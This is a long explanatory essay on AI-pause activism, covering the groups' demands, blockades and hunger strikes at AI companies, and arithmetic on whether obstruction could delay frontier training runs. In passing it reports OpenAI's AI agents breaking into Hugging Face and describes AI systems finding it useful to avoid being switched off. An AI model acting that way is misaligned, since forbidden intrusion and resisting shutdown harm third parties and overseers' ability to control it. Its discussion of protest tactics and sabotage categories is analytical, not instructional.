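# When, if ever, should advocates of an AI pause turn to direct action against training runs?

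## What do pause advocates want, and what counts as direct action?

The movement to pause artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose collection of campaign groups, researchers and volunteers who want to halt the development of more capable AI models, either for a fixed time or until their makers can show the models are safe. It began in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its members have mostly written letters, lobbied politicians and marched. Since 2024, a few have also blocked the doors of AI companies or gone on hunger strike outside, tactics that others in the movement consider wrong or unwise.

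Direct action means acting against something activists object to, for example by blocking it or refusing to take part in it, instead of only asking others to change it. Whether it makes sense depends a good deal on what the activists want, because an AI company could grant some of their demands right away but could not grant others on its own.

### Training runs and the fear behind the demands

A training run is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that produces a new AI model. The chips process vast amounts of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, a little at a time to improve its output. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 10²⁵ FLOPs. Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google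 DeepMind, train the most capable models.

Pause advocates focus on training because an untrained model can do no harm, while a trained one is a file that people can copy. Large runs also need so much hardware and electricity that a government might be able to find them. PauseAI (2024), the largest of the protest groups, lists chip tracking, energy monitoring and data centre inspections as ways to check for such runs, and points out that very few firms make the chips. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) bases a treaty on the same idea, with an international body that would monitor AI development and ban large-scale training. Sceptics doubt that this would work. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* describes a run as needing only a data centre with the right equipment and being otherwise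 close to invisible. PauseAI itself expects runs to become harder to detect, since training gets cheaper every year and might one day need only a few thousand dollars, which is partly why its members are in a hurry.

Pause advocates fear superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended, a problem that researchers call alignment. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence* says that if anyone builds one with today's methods, everyone on Earth will die, and insists that this is not an exaggeration. Few experts go so far, but the worry extends to people inside AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's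 *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build more capable successors that in turn do the same, makes the fear more pressing. It could speed up development until people no longer had time to check one model before it had built the next, and a flaw in the first might pass to the second. OpenAI and Anthropic both deny that fully autonomous RSI is happening yet, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. Both accept that their models already speed up parts of the work.

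### The demands

The first demand to reach a wide public came in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter specified that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general. More than 30,000 people signed, but the companies did not pause. In October 2025 the institute published a stronger statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists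 Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists first signatories ranging from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon.

PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in May 2023, took its name from the letter but dropped the six-month limit. It wants a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, that would have to approve large training runs and the release of the resulting models. Nobody could train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until their safety could be guaranteed. In 2024, PauseAI defined these as systems with more than 10¹² parameters, trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, or likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. PauseAI thinks individual countries can start immediately, but that the pause must become global because neither countries nor companies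 will hold back for long while their rivals continue. Frontier companies passed GPT-4 long ago, so applying the threshold literally would now stop every frontier run. More recently, PauseAI has asked for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems", as quoted in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

Stop AI, a smaller group based in San Francisco, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, disband the companies devoted to general-purpose AI and destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4. Its members argue that no experiment could ever show that a smarter-than-human system would stay safe for good. The limit on training would start at 10²⁵ FLOPs and fall to 10¹², an amount of arithmetic that an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Stop AI admits that this might bring down infrastructure that relies on AI, but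 prefers that to extinction. PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case its pause would also be permanent, but unlike Stop AI it would let future evidence decide the question.

The call to ban RSI, which gathered force in the autumn of 2026, is a much smaller demand. Ban RSI held a rally, *Their IPO. Our lives*, outside Anthropic's offices on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading. The organisers accept that AI already helps to build AI, but they would forbid companies to use any AI stronger than today's to build its successor. They say this would keep progress from speeding up but would not slow it, and they would prefer a full, coordinated pause. *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (Raemon, 2026) describes the main request as a government ban, a voluntary stop by the companies, or both.

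Other proposals are milder. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), civil society groups call on governments to limit RSI until it can be done safely, with a common threshold that somebody other than the companies verifies. Participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates in July 2026 asked only that nobody run fully automated RSI without the means to monitor and halt it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Rules of this kind govern how a company uses its existing models inside its own offices, which is probably harder for protesters and inspectors to see from outside than a hall full of chips.

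Stop the AI Race, a campaign that has marched through San Francisco several times, wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Sloan (2026) joined because of this demand and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, as *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* explains. A chief executive could make such a promise in an afternoon but cannot deliver a United Nations treaty or a permanent worldwide ban, so a protest outside a company for either of those can at most push the company to lobby for it.

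### The range of tactics

Lawful protest, such as petitions, rallies and marches, is at the mild end of the range. PauseAI typically protests this way. It advertised its February 2026 demonstration in Brussels as "peaceful, lawful, and authorized" and had police permission beforehand.

A further step is to withdraw cooperation, as workers do when they strike or resign and customers do when they boycott. This is usually legal, but it is direct action in the full sense because a company cannot train models without researchers or pay for them without revenue. On 17 September 2026, marchers in San Francisco called on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month and joined the November protest outside its offices, where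 he called for a ban on RSI.

Hunger strikers harm only themselves and usually break no law. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, spent 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025. Elliot Callender began a fast at the same offices in November 2026 and told Tom's Hardware that a strike of 40 days or more "would be bad press for Anthropic". A hunger strike puts pressure on the company's reputation but doesn't interrupt its computing, so it is direct action only in a loose sense.

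Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent, conscientious law-breaking meant to change a law, policy or practice. Obstruction is nonviolently preventing people or work from going ahead, for example by sitting in a doorway. The two often coincide. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* describes one such case, in which members of Stop AI blocked Anthropic's entrance on the day of the November rally and police arrested about four of them. But a person can commit civil disobedience without getting in anyone's way, such as by refusing to leave a public square, and obstructing work in secret isn't civil disobedience because it isn't open.

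Sabotage means deliberately damaging property or equipment to stop its use. Violence against people goes further, and PauseAI and Stop AI both reject it. Both groups condemned the attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

Activists disagree about several of the borders between these categories, especially whether sabotage counts as violence. On a narrow definition, violence is physical harm to people, so wrecking an unattended machine is not violent. Stop AI uses a broader definition that includes it. Small acts are hard to classify under either definition. In 2025, two activists from the climate group Extinction Rebellion sprayed chalk slogans on the windows of Meta's New York office, which is closer to graffiti than to sabotage because the windows still worked as well as before. Chaining a door shut, as Stop AI has done, breaks nothing, but it coerces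 the people inside more than sitting on the step does.

Both mild and severe forms of direct action can be legal or illegal. A mass resignation could hurt a frontier company far more than a sit-in and still be lawful. A group that rules out law-breaking can therefore still take direct action, but it gives up the forms that a few dozen outsiders can carry out by themselves.

### Persuading and preventing

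The same sit-in can be communicative, aiming to persuade the public or those in power, and preventive, aiming to stop the harm itself. Stop AI claims both purposes in its proposal. It says its protests are meant to raise awareness, and it hopes to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from research on campaigns against governments. A few paragraphs later, it asserts that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres.

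These two claims need different support. A communicative blockade can last ten minutes and still succeed if people hear of it and think better of the cause. It fails if it annoys the audience or they never learn what the protest was about. Arrest may help, because a trial brings more attention, and Stop AI looked forward to putting the extinction threat before a jury. A preventive blockade has to delay something. It fails if the staff work from home or the run continues in another state, even if press coverage is sympathetic, and arrest ends it.

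Stopping a training run by force of numbers also needs a stronger moral justification than breaking a minor law to be heard, because the blockaders take the decision for everyone instead of leaving it to the public. They need better grounds for believing both that the danger is real and that the blockade will avert it. A resignation can both hinder the work and help someone be heard. By resigning, Coxon withdrew his labour and gave reporters a reason to listen to him.

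### PauseAI, Stop AI and the law

Anyone who joins a PauseAI demonstration pledges to obey all applicable laws and to cooperate with the police unless their instructions conflict with the protester's own rights or safety. The same code forbids physical and verbal aggression because, PauseAI writes, "violence is the quickest way to undermine our message". PauseAI also forbids threats in its online forums and events, with penalties up to a permanent ban and a report to the authorities.

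The code gives no reason for its rule on law-breaking, but the likeliest one is in the group's statement of values. Outsiders often dismiss its concerns as crazy, so PauseAI tells members to be "extra careful to not look crazy" and to mention that many of them have technical backgrounds. A photograph of an arrest would hurt such a group more than one the public already listens to. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation, offers a more principled reason. In Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), she describes her lobbying in Washington as "democratic change through democratic means". As early as May 2024, PauseAI's leaders told Wired that they were not considering sit-ins, according to Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*

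Stop AI shares this fear but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues in its proposal that a criminal record won't matter if everyone is dead. It cites the British climate group Just Stop Oil as proof that a few people blockading roads and entrances can win political demands. Stop AI concedes that peaceful civil disobedience may not work but considers it worth trying. It promises never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does.

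Stop AI grew out of PauseAI. Its founders, Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance, which the group did not allow, according to Morgan (2026), who interviewed Reichstadter. Reichstadter had already protested for other causes. In 2022 he fasted for two weeks in Miami over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, because they pushed for illegal tactics. In PauseAI's milder account, in Transformer, its leaders would not let the pair take illegal direct action, so the two founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since the split, although Kirchner helped to organise a PauseAI protest in 2024, perhaps before the split.

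Neither founder is still in the group. Morgan says Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Stop AI has since written that it removed him. In November 2025, Kirchner allegedly struck Matthew Hall, the new leader, after Hall refused him access to the group's money. Hall recalls him saying that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled Kirchner, told the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and published a statement that it remained nonviolent.

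## What direct action has been taken against AI companies?

Most direct action against AI companies so far has taken place outside a few offices in San Francisco and has often involved the same people. Guido Reichstadter, co-founder of Stop AI, took part in a protest at OpenAI where a door was chained, fasted for a month outside Anthropic, and later joined a sit-in on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Students in Washington and activists in London have tried similar tactics. So have opponents of data centres, though most of them want something other than a pause.

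### The blockades of OpenAI

Stop AI began blockading OpenAI's San Francisco offices in September 2024. In October it explained its reasons in a post titled "Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI" on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. According to Techdirt, the group modelled itself on the climate campaigns Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and its slogans included "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!" Co-founder Sam Kirchner told an interviewer that the fear of extinction was "the primary emotional thing driving us".

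The blockade on Saturday 22 February 2025 is the most fully documented, because it led to a trial. Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* reported that about 35 people came. Stop AI had announced that at least six of them would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported that the group demanded that OpenAI close and that the government permanently ban artificial general intelligence.

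According to the trial evidence in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, protesters chained and locked OpenAI's front door and sat in front of it, and OpenAI called the police to remove them. The officers told them they were on private property and could continue on the public pavement a few feet away. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain. KTVU, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported three arrests. A jury later convicted one of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn.

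If the protesters had accepted the officers' offer to move to the pavement, they would have kept their signs, their chants and nearly the same audience. By breaking the law, they also kept the door locked until the police cut the chain, and they were arrested. The lock probably delayed little work on a Saturday, so the action made sense mainly as communication.

The protest's message was divided, because many in the crowd also wanted a federal investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. While some protesters locked the doors, the crowd chanted "When whistleblowers die, resistance is justified." Golden Gate Xpress gave much of its report to the Balaji case, and its readers would have learned rather little about why Stop AI wants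 a ban.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On the first day of his fast outside Anthropic, Reichstadter delivered a letter asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI and to do everything in his power to stop the race with other companies. Reichstadter said he would wait outside until he had an answer (Thubron, 2025, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*). He was also awaiting trial over the chained doors at OpenAI.

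Michaël Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France, joined Reichstadter on 5 September by starting a fast outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. Denys Sheremet fasted there too. Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter had. He wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, to say he would release no more frontier models if the other frontier companies also stopped. Such a promise binds nobody until the rivals make it too, and Trazzi hoped enough of them would do so publicly to produce a coordinated pause.

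Trazzi fainted within a week and stopped fasting on the advice of two doctors (The San Francisco Standard, 2025). Sheremet continued for a while, but the London strike had ended by the time Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, according to Davis (2026) in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*.

Morgan writes that Business Insider, The Verge and Futurism covered the strikes, but neither company responded. Reichstadter had said he would wait for an answer, but he went home without one. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* states that the strike failed to pause Anthropic's work.

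The fasts may have helped the movement more than they affected the companies. Trazzi became an organiser of Stop the AI Race, which asks chief executives for much the same conditional promise he had sought from Hassabis. Its march in San Francisco the following March drew nearly 200 people by Futurism's count, including Reichstadter. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history up to then. It is unclear whether he could have organised it without fasting first.

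### Occupations and interruptions in 2026

On 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. They unfurled a banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs accusing the company of buying senators. After two hours, police cleared the lobby and arrested 13 of the activists for unlawful entry (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

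This occupation led to the most arrests of any action at an AI company's premises recorded here, but it had little to do with a pause. The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, organised it as part of a month of events in more than 20 states urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech". Raya Gupta, one of the student organisers, spoke about jobs after college, clean drinking water and technology companies buying elections. A government could address all of these complaints without restricting frontier training.

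In London, a group called Pull The Plug disrupts AI industry events. It started in January 2026, has about 300 members and takes money from an anonymous donor who works in the AI industry, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. In September one member climbed on a chair at a packed AI conference and told the audience that the men in charge of the technology were at best incompetent. The clip drew 153,000 likes on Instagram and a mention in the Washington Post. In October four activists disrupted an industry dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was speaking, shouting and holding up a banner until staff wrestled them out. Emma, a bartender who had never taken direct action before, filmed it and said she wanted to show other people they were not powerless.

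The dinner presumably went on without them, and Emma describes the purpose as more about morale than delay. That aim is modest, and the group could achieve it.

### The day of Anthropic's listing

Stop AI protesters sang outside Anthropic's headquarters on Tuesday 17 November 2026, two days before the company's shares began trading. Anthropic did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026).

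Thursday began with a lawful rally for a ban on RSI. More than 100 people came, and the speakers included Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he was worried about where AI development was heading. Around noon, Stop AI began blocking the entrance to Anthropic's headquarters. Dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway, and private guards failed to persuade them to leave, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who was among them, said Anthropic was the company closest to RSI and called its entrance a "crime scene".

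At about 2.30 pm, police arrested four people at the request of the building's owner, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Reichstadter was one of them. Officers then formed a wall in front of the door while the remaining protesters paced around the building with their signs, according to Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026). The four left with citations and a court date.

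The blockade obstructed an office doorway for roughly two and a half hours. It did not affect Anthropic's listing, which took place on an exchange in New York. The shares sold for $83 each in the offering, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17.

Police also arrested several people at a protest outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, according to its organisers. Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’* quotes one of those arrested demanding that companies "freeze reckless AI development" and that taxpayers not bail out the industry when its bubble bursts. A freeze resembles a pause, but the campaign behind the protest was mostly worried about pension funds holding the industry's shares.

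### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

Four days after the listing, on 23 November, Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a fast outside the same building. He had already spent more than a month demonstrating in front of OpenAI, and he was planning actions at the United States Capitol when Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) interviewed him in October.

Callender wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement, spend its money on lobbying for a treaty, and warn its users. He has published eight conditions and says he will end his hunger strike if any one of them is met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists the conditions.

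Anthropic could meet two of the eight. It could stop all its AI work, including training, and spend at least four fifths of its money on lobbying for a two-country treaty on AI. Or it could put a warning on every product under the heading "AI might kill everyone". The warning would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gather resources or avoid being switched off (instrumental convergence). It would also have to state how long researchers have discussed human extinction, and mention that OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face earlier in 2026.

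Governments could meet two more conditions, either by ratifying a treaty that halts AI development or, in the case of California or the federal government, by using executive powers to halt RSI at home. Under the other four, Callender will stop if he finds a better use for his time, such as work on improving human cognition, if somebody produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, if civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours, or if his health declines past limits he has set.

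The warning label would be by far the easiest of these demands for Anthropic to meet. As Pho noted, the company has already told investors in its listing documents that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Callender is asking it to tell customers the same thing more bluntly. But a label would not slow any training run, and his fast could end with Anthropic's research continuing at the same pace.

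Callender's health limits are sensible, but they also remove some of the pressure, because a hunger strike works partly through the prospect of a death on the target's doorstep. A company that knows the striker means to stop before that point can wait. It would still face bad press, which Callender told Tom's Hardware he is counting on.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several people sat with him around a table of empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked about the protest. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). If Anthropic puts up the warning, he intends to make the same demand of OpenAI.

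### Arrests over data centres

Wilkins observes that police have arrested a growing number of Americans at AI-related protests, and that some of those arrests followed town hall meetings. The people involved are often neighbours or climate activists who object to data centres.

A blockade in Brooklyn on 30 November 2026 shows how mixed the motives can be. About 50 people blocked the entrances of a state office building and then sat down in a nearby intersection, where police handcuffed demonstrators after several warnings, according to the Polish-language Super Express article *„To doprowadzi do więzień ICE”. Nowa ustawa wywołała oburzenie w Nowym Jorku*. They opposed a bill in Congress that would speed up permits for large construction projects and make them harder to challenge in court. Environmental groups feared it would lead to more pipelines and more data centres, which need water and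 electricity, while immigration activists feared more detention centres.

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' candidate for Speaker of the House, has an office in the building. His staff defended the right to protest peacefully and regretted that some participants had blocked state employees. Jeffries had already said he would not help rush the bill through before the end of the session, so the blockade did not cause that decision.

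Another coalition, of technology workers, trade unionists and climate organisers, has called a weekend of protests in at least 30 countries for 23 and 24 January. Its reasons, given in Common Dreams' *Down With Data Centers*, include layoffs, surveillance, military use of AI, and the water and power that data centres consume, but not superintelligence.

Some of this activism could slow AI development more than anything Stop AI has done, by blocking data centres that companies need to train models. But a tally of "anti-AI arrests" would badly overstate how many pause advocates are willing to break the law. The 13 students in Washington and the Brooklyn protesters should be counted separately from the three people at OpenAI's door and the four at Anthropic's.

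### What the actions achieved

Nobody has reported that any of these actions interrupted a training run. They took place at offices, a conference, a hotel and a stock exchange, and none took place where a company trains its models. Among obstructions of AI companies' premises whose length is known, the longest was at Anthropic and lasted about two and a half hours.

No company is known to have changed a policy because of these actions either. The closest to a concession is a passage in Anthropic's prospectus, described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*, in which the company accepts that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would not be safe and discusses possible policy changes to keep people in control. Anthropic published this before the November sit-in and Callender's fast. It had also disclosed that its technology had passed a threshold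 that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement, which explains the passage better than one man's protest 14 months earlier.

The protests could still have affected the companies internally in ways outsiders cannot see. Many people at Anthropic worry about the same risks as the protesters, and walking past a hunger striker every morning might start arguments among them. David Krueger, a speaker at the November rally who runs the AI risk awareness nonprofit Evitable, doubted this. He told IBTimes UK that some of the staff had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

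The activists were most successful at getting press coverage. Within ten days of starting his fast, Callender had appeared in Gizmodo, TechSpot, Tom's Hardware and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, without help or an arrest. Pho's story and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) both led with the arrests at the sit-in on the day of the listing, although the lawful rally had featured former insiders from two frontier companies and made a specific demand. Both stories also explained RSI. Reporters had other reasons to be outside Anthropic on the day of the largest public offering ever, so it is hard to say how much coverage the arrests added and how much they redirected.

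PauseAI's recruitment has tracked the news more closely than it has tracked any blockade. Formosa Deportiva reported that volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, and reached 681 in the week when Coxon resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the news from that of the protests. But resigning is also a form of direct action, and no blockade or hunger strike has a comparable sign-up figure.

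### Is the movement ready for drastic measures?

Pho put this question in a headline on 2 December and described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. The gap was visible at a protest outside Anthropic, where more than 100 people opposed a technology that many of them think could end humanity. Dozens blocked the doorway, and police arrested four.

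One reason for the gap is that the movement did most of its early work out of sight, through researchers inside the companies and advisers in government, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* described in November 2025. People with that background risk losing their access if they take direct action. The article appeared just after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by a senior Stop AI activist, an episode unlikely to have reassured them about activism.

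Katja Grace, who was at the November protest, thinks her peers are too cautious. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), published nine days before the protest, she argues that regulating AI too much would be a very small mistake compared with regulating it too little. She also says that some people treat the public like "a kind of wild and crazy god" that one might awaken with unpredictable results, whereas she thinks involving the public is not very dangerous. Her argument supports talking to far more people, but it does not settle whether to break the law. A reader could accept all of it and conclude that the movement should keep its marches lawful so that more people will join.

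The movement's size and growth support the same conclusion, at least for now. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* said in April 2026 that everyone at the March protest would have fitted into a couple of commuter train carriages, and argued that the movement needs a broader base. PauseAI has since grown quickly without breaking any laws. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, says that a large part of the world's population is suddenly waking up, and that he now has hope that "we could actually survive this situation". Anyone who believes this has an obvious reason not to change tactics. Reichstadter sees the blockades as a way to the same end, and told the crowd in November that theirs was a first step towards mass collective action.

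Callender's reasons are more personal. He told Marketplace that he now walks across a road in front of moving cars, because saving ten seconds is worth a one in 100 million chance of being hit, and that it would not be worth it if he had a lot more time left. His arithmetic is roughly right. Ten seconds divided by that probability is a billion seconds, or about 32 years, so the risk is worth taking only for someone who expects to live less than that. A healthy man of 22 would normally expect more than 50 years. People who agree with Callender about how little time is left will see less to lose from a hunger strike or a criminal record than people who expect to grow old.

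He said this at a picnic for people worried about AI. The organiser had held it in a park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, hoping that staff from the two companies might meet there and work out a deal. Another guest, Matthew Khoriaty, also believed the world was at risk. He had turned down a job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year and taken a fellowship at an AI safety nonprofit that paid a third as much.

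## Could obstruction slow a training run?

Stop AI claims that a small group could halt the development of human-level AI by barricading buildings. A preventive blockade succeeds only if it delays the next, more capable model. Pause advocates need that delay at every company, because they think a superintelligence would be just as deadly whoever built it.

### Why a blocked office leaves the chips running

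Training runs take place in data centres, usually far from the company's offices. Engineers start a run over a network and can monitor it from home. They regularly save copies of the partly trained model because hardware failures are common among thousands of chips, and after a failure they resume from the latest copy.

Google showed during the pandemic that a training run depends little on an office. Its buildings were mostly empty from March 2020 until April 2022, and during that period it trained PaLM, then one of the largest language models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that the run took 64 days. No sit-in could keep staff out of a company's buildings for as long as the pandemic did.

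Companies can also split a run across more than one cluster of linked chips, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. A frontier company usually runs several clusters at once, some for training and others for experiments or serving customers.

Large training runs last about three months. According to Epoch AI, training took 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1 and 90 for Grok 3, the newest of these models, which dates from February 2025. The November sit-in at Anthropic lasted roughly a thousandth as long as a 90-day run, so it would have barely delayed one even if the chips had been in the building.

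Runs have probably become longer since. Epoch AI estimates that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but expects it to level off at around nine months, which companies may reach in 2027. The reason for this limit also matters for blockades. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year and chips about 1.35 times as good for their price, so a given budget buys about 4.05 times as much useful computation every year. If a company needs a model in *t* years, it can start now, or wait *w* years and then compute for the remaining *t* − *w* at a rate 4.05^*w* times higher. The total computation, (*t* − *w*) × 4.05^*w*, is largest when the remaining time equals 1/ln 4.05 years, which is 8.6 months. A company with more time than that gets more computation if it waits before starting.

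A company that starts a training run late recovers some of the lost time because algorithms improve during the delay. If a blockade held up the start of a 90-day run by 90 days, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the run would then need only about 69 days on the same chips. The company would finish about 69 days late instead of 90.

Obstruction might do more damage to the work that comes before a run. Epoch AI explains that companies first test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. A company without researchers would soon have no new models worth training. But researchers locked out of one building can work in another, and companies need them for less of the work than they used to. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches article on Anthropic's safety pledges, reports that by the company's own index, its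 model Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic lost more research time to Jacob Coxon's resignation than to the sit-in, unless someone equally good has already replaced him.

### The substitution argument

Suppose, all the same, that protesters found a nonviolent way to hold up a frontier company for months. A rival might then finish first.

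Suppose the leading company is *L* days ahead of its nearest rival, and obstruction delays it by *d* days. The rival would match the leader's next model *L* days after the leader would have finished it, so obstruction delays the frontier by the smaller of *d* and *L*. If the leader is 30 days ahead and protesters delay it by 90, the rival finishes first and the frontier moves back only 30 days.

A blockade shorter than the lead avoids this problem, because each day the leader loses gives everyone an extra day. The sit-ins so far have been that short, but a gain of two and a half hours matters little.

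Obstruction becomes harder when the leader has several rivals. To push the frontier back by *D* days, protesters have to delay the leader by *D* days and each company that trails it by fewer than *D* days by the difference. If two American rivals trail by 30 and 60 days and a Chinese company trails by 210, a 90-day delay would take 180 days of obstruction, with 90 at the leader, 60 at the second company and 30 at the third. A delay of a year would take 1,160 days of obstruction at four companies in two countries. Pause advocates want at least that long. Even Amodei, who opposes a pause, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down enough to gain a year or two for improving alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

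### How far ahead is the leader?

The hypothetical gaps above are close to the real ones. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model ability for roughly a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimates that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

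These figures suggest that stopping one American company would delay the frontier by a few months at most, and stopping all of them by perhaps half a year to a year. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and develop further, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average in 2026.

Many organisations have the computing power to take over if a leading developer is obstructed. Counting only those whose run lengths Epoch AI knows, six had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs by February 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and the French company Mistral. Frontier models may also need less computation than outsiders assume. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs each, including some that advanced the frontier, according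 to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). xAI had used more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs on Grok 3 almost two years earlier. A lack of know-how therefore probably holds the followers back more than a lack of chips, and know-how spreads when researchers change jobs.

Outsiders cannot measure *L* accurately, because they see only what companies release. Anthropic has three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, and the last scores well above its best public model. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. A group that planned a blockade around the public rankings might pick the wrong company.

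### When the assumptions fail

The 30-day answer assumes that the rival neither speeds up nor depends on the leader's results. The table keeps the leader's delay at 90 days and varies only what happens to the rival, which would finish on day 30 without any obstruction.

| Effect on the rival | Rival finishes | Leader finishes | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 30 | Day 90 | 30 days |
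| It speeds up by 10 days | Day 20 | Day 90 | 20 days |
| It loses half as much time as the leader | Day 75 | Day 90 | 75 days |
| It loses as much time as the leader | Day 120 | Day 90 | 90 days |

A rival might speed up if the leader's customers, investors or frustrated staff moved to it. If it gained more than 30 days this way, the blockade would make frontier models arrive sooner. A rival might also slow down if it no longer felt pressure from the leader, which would lengthen the delay.

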